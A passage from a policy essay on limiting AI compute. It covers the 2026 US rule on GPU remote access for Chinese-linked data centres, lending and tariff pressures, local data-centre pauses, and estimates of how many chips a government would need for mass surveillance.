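In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce a Biden-era rule on worldwide chip exports. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese companies with subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia may then have bought Nvidia chips without the licences they needed. A year later BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, confirmed that Chinese-owned firms needed licences wherever they were, but it did not require existing data centres to stop operating.

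Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an American export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts American-owned buyers. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on a significant scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

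The government sets the limit for "significant" at a total score of 12 million. A chip's score is the number of trillions of calculations it does per second multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, so a provider can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer across several small sites.

It is too early to measure the effect, but the Chinese laboratories appear to take it seriously. The Business Times reported in November that Moonshot, a leading one, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all overseas access.

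The rule depends on exporters knowing whom a data centre will serve, which satellites and permits don't show. It therefore gives chip sellers and cloud companies a strong reason to find out who their customers are. But it doesn't distinguish between customers by what they do, so a Chinese company that recommends videos faces the same limit as one that helps the police. The process was also slow, with 18 months between the announcement that opened the gap and the rule that closed it, about as long as a data centre takes to build.

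### Finance

Lenders can refuse a project and regulators can make it more expensive, but neither has held back a well-connected builder for long. In December 2025 the investment firm Blue Owl reportedly declined to put about $10 billion into the Saline Township site. By April 2026 crews were laying the first building's foundations, and Epoch AI still projected that the site would be complete at the end of 2028.

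Virginia's regulator has approved an electricity tariff for very large customers that starts in January 2027. These customers must pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve and 60% of the generation capacity, whether they use it or not. The tariff should discourage developers from reserving power for projects they may never build, but it would not stop a government that badly wanted a data centre, because the government would pay the charges.

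### When the government is the builder

Governments control permits, grid approvals and export licences, so these protect people from a private company much better than from the state. A national government can build on its own land, invoke emergency powers and exempt its projects. Export controls restrain only other countries' governments, and only those the exporting government disapproves of.

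A federal system weakens this objection. New York stalled the Constitution Pipeline despite federal approval, and a judge let the NAACP's case against xAI proceed despite the Justice Department's objection. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, yet Democratic-run New York and Republican-run Texas paused data centres within three weeks of each other. An American president who wanted new capacity quickly would have to overcome many such governments or build on federal land. In a centralised state with obedient courts, no other authority could refuse a permit.

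A second difficulty is that most national policy has aimed to shorten the delays. The US government published an AI action plan in July 2025 that promoted data centre construction. In January 2026 the administration and a group of governors agreed to press PJM for an emergency auction that would make technology companies pay for new power plants. Even FERC's eight-month process, which compares well with the others in the table, was meant to connect data centres faster. It moved quickly largely because an energy secretary used a rarely invoked legal power to start it, and a request to slow construction might not have had such a sponsor.

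The local opponents who lengthen the delays are mostly worried about things other than AI-driven control. The Memphis draft law lists electricity, water, noise, vibration, traffic and air quality, and Boise's reasons are much the same. These are good reasons for a city to object, but a developer who fixed every problem on the list could still run any kind of surveillance in the building. The time a pause creates goes into zoning codes, and very little of it goes into rules on what the state may do with AI.

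Rules on how AI is used don't depend on new construction. The EU AI Act's bans, in force since February 2025, apply to cameras and chips that are already installed. They cover live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for serious crimes. But the Act does not cover national security or military uses, which leaves out the agencies that would matter most in an attempt to take control.

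### A buffer that shrinks

Almost all the measures described above exempt existing projects. New York let complete applications proceed, Texas left operating data centres alone, and Lordstown, Ohio, banned only future data centres, so its Stargate site can go ahead. This is fair to the owners, who built under the old rules, but it also means that a restriction on new capacity takes effect only after the projects already in the pipeline are finished.

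If Congress banned new AI data centres today but let builders finish those under construction, the world's stock of AI chips might still nearly triple by April 2028. Watching every American camera at one frame a second would take half of today's stock but less than a fifth of the 2028 stock. A legislature that counted four years from today would be protecting itself against an actor with today's chips, even though that actor's supply would keep growing.

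Limits on new capacity still restrain actors who start late or have few chips. A government that depends on Huawei's small output has no large stock of chips to seize, and the November rule makes it harder to rent them.

How much this helps depends on what the actor wants to do. For a company working for the government of a country of ten million people under an American arms embargo, reading all the country's messages would take about 70 H100-equivalents at Dwarkesh Patel's prices. That is less than a tenth of the new limit, so the rule would not affect it. Watching the country's cameras would take 58,000, far over the limit. But if better software keeps tripling what the same chips can do each year, the camera monitoring would fit under the limit in about four years unless the limit were lowered.
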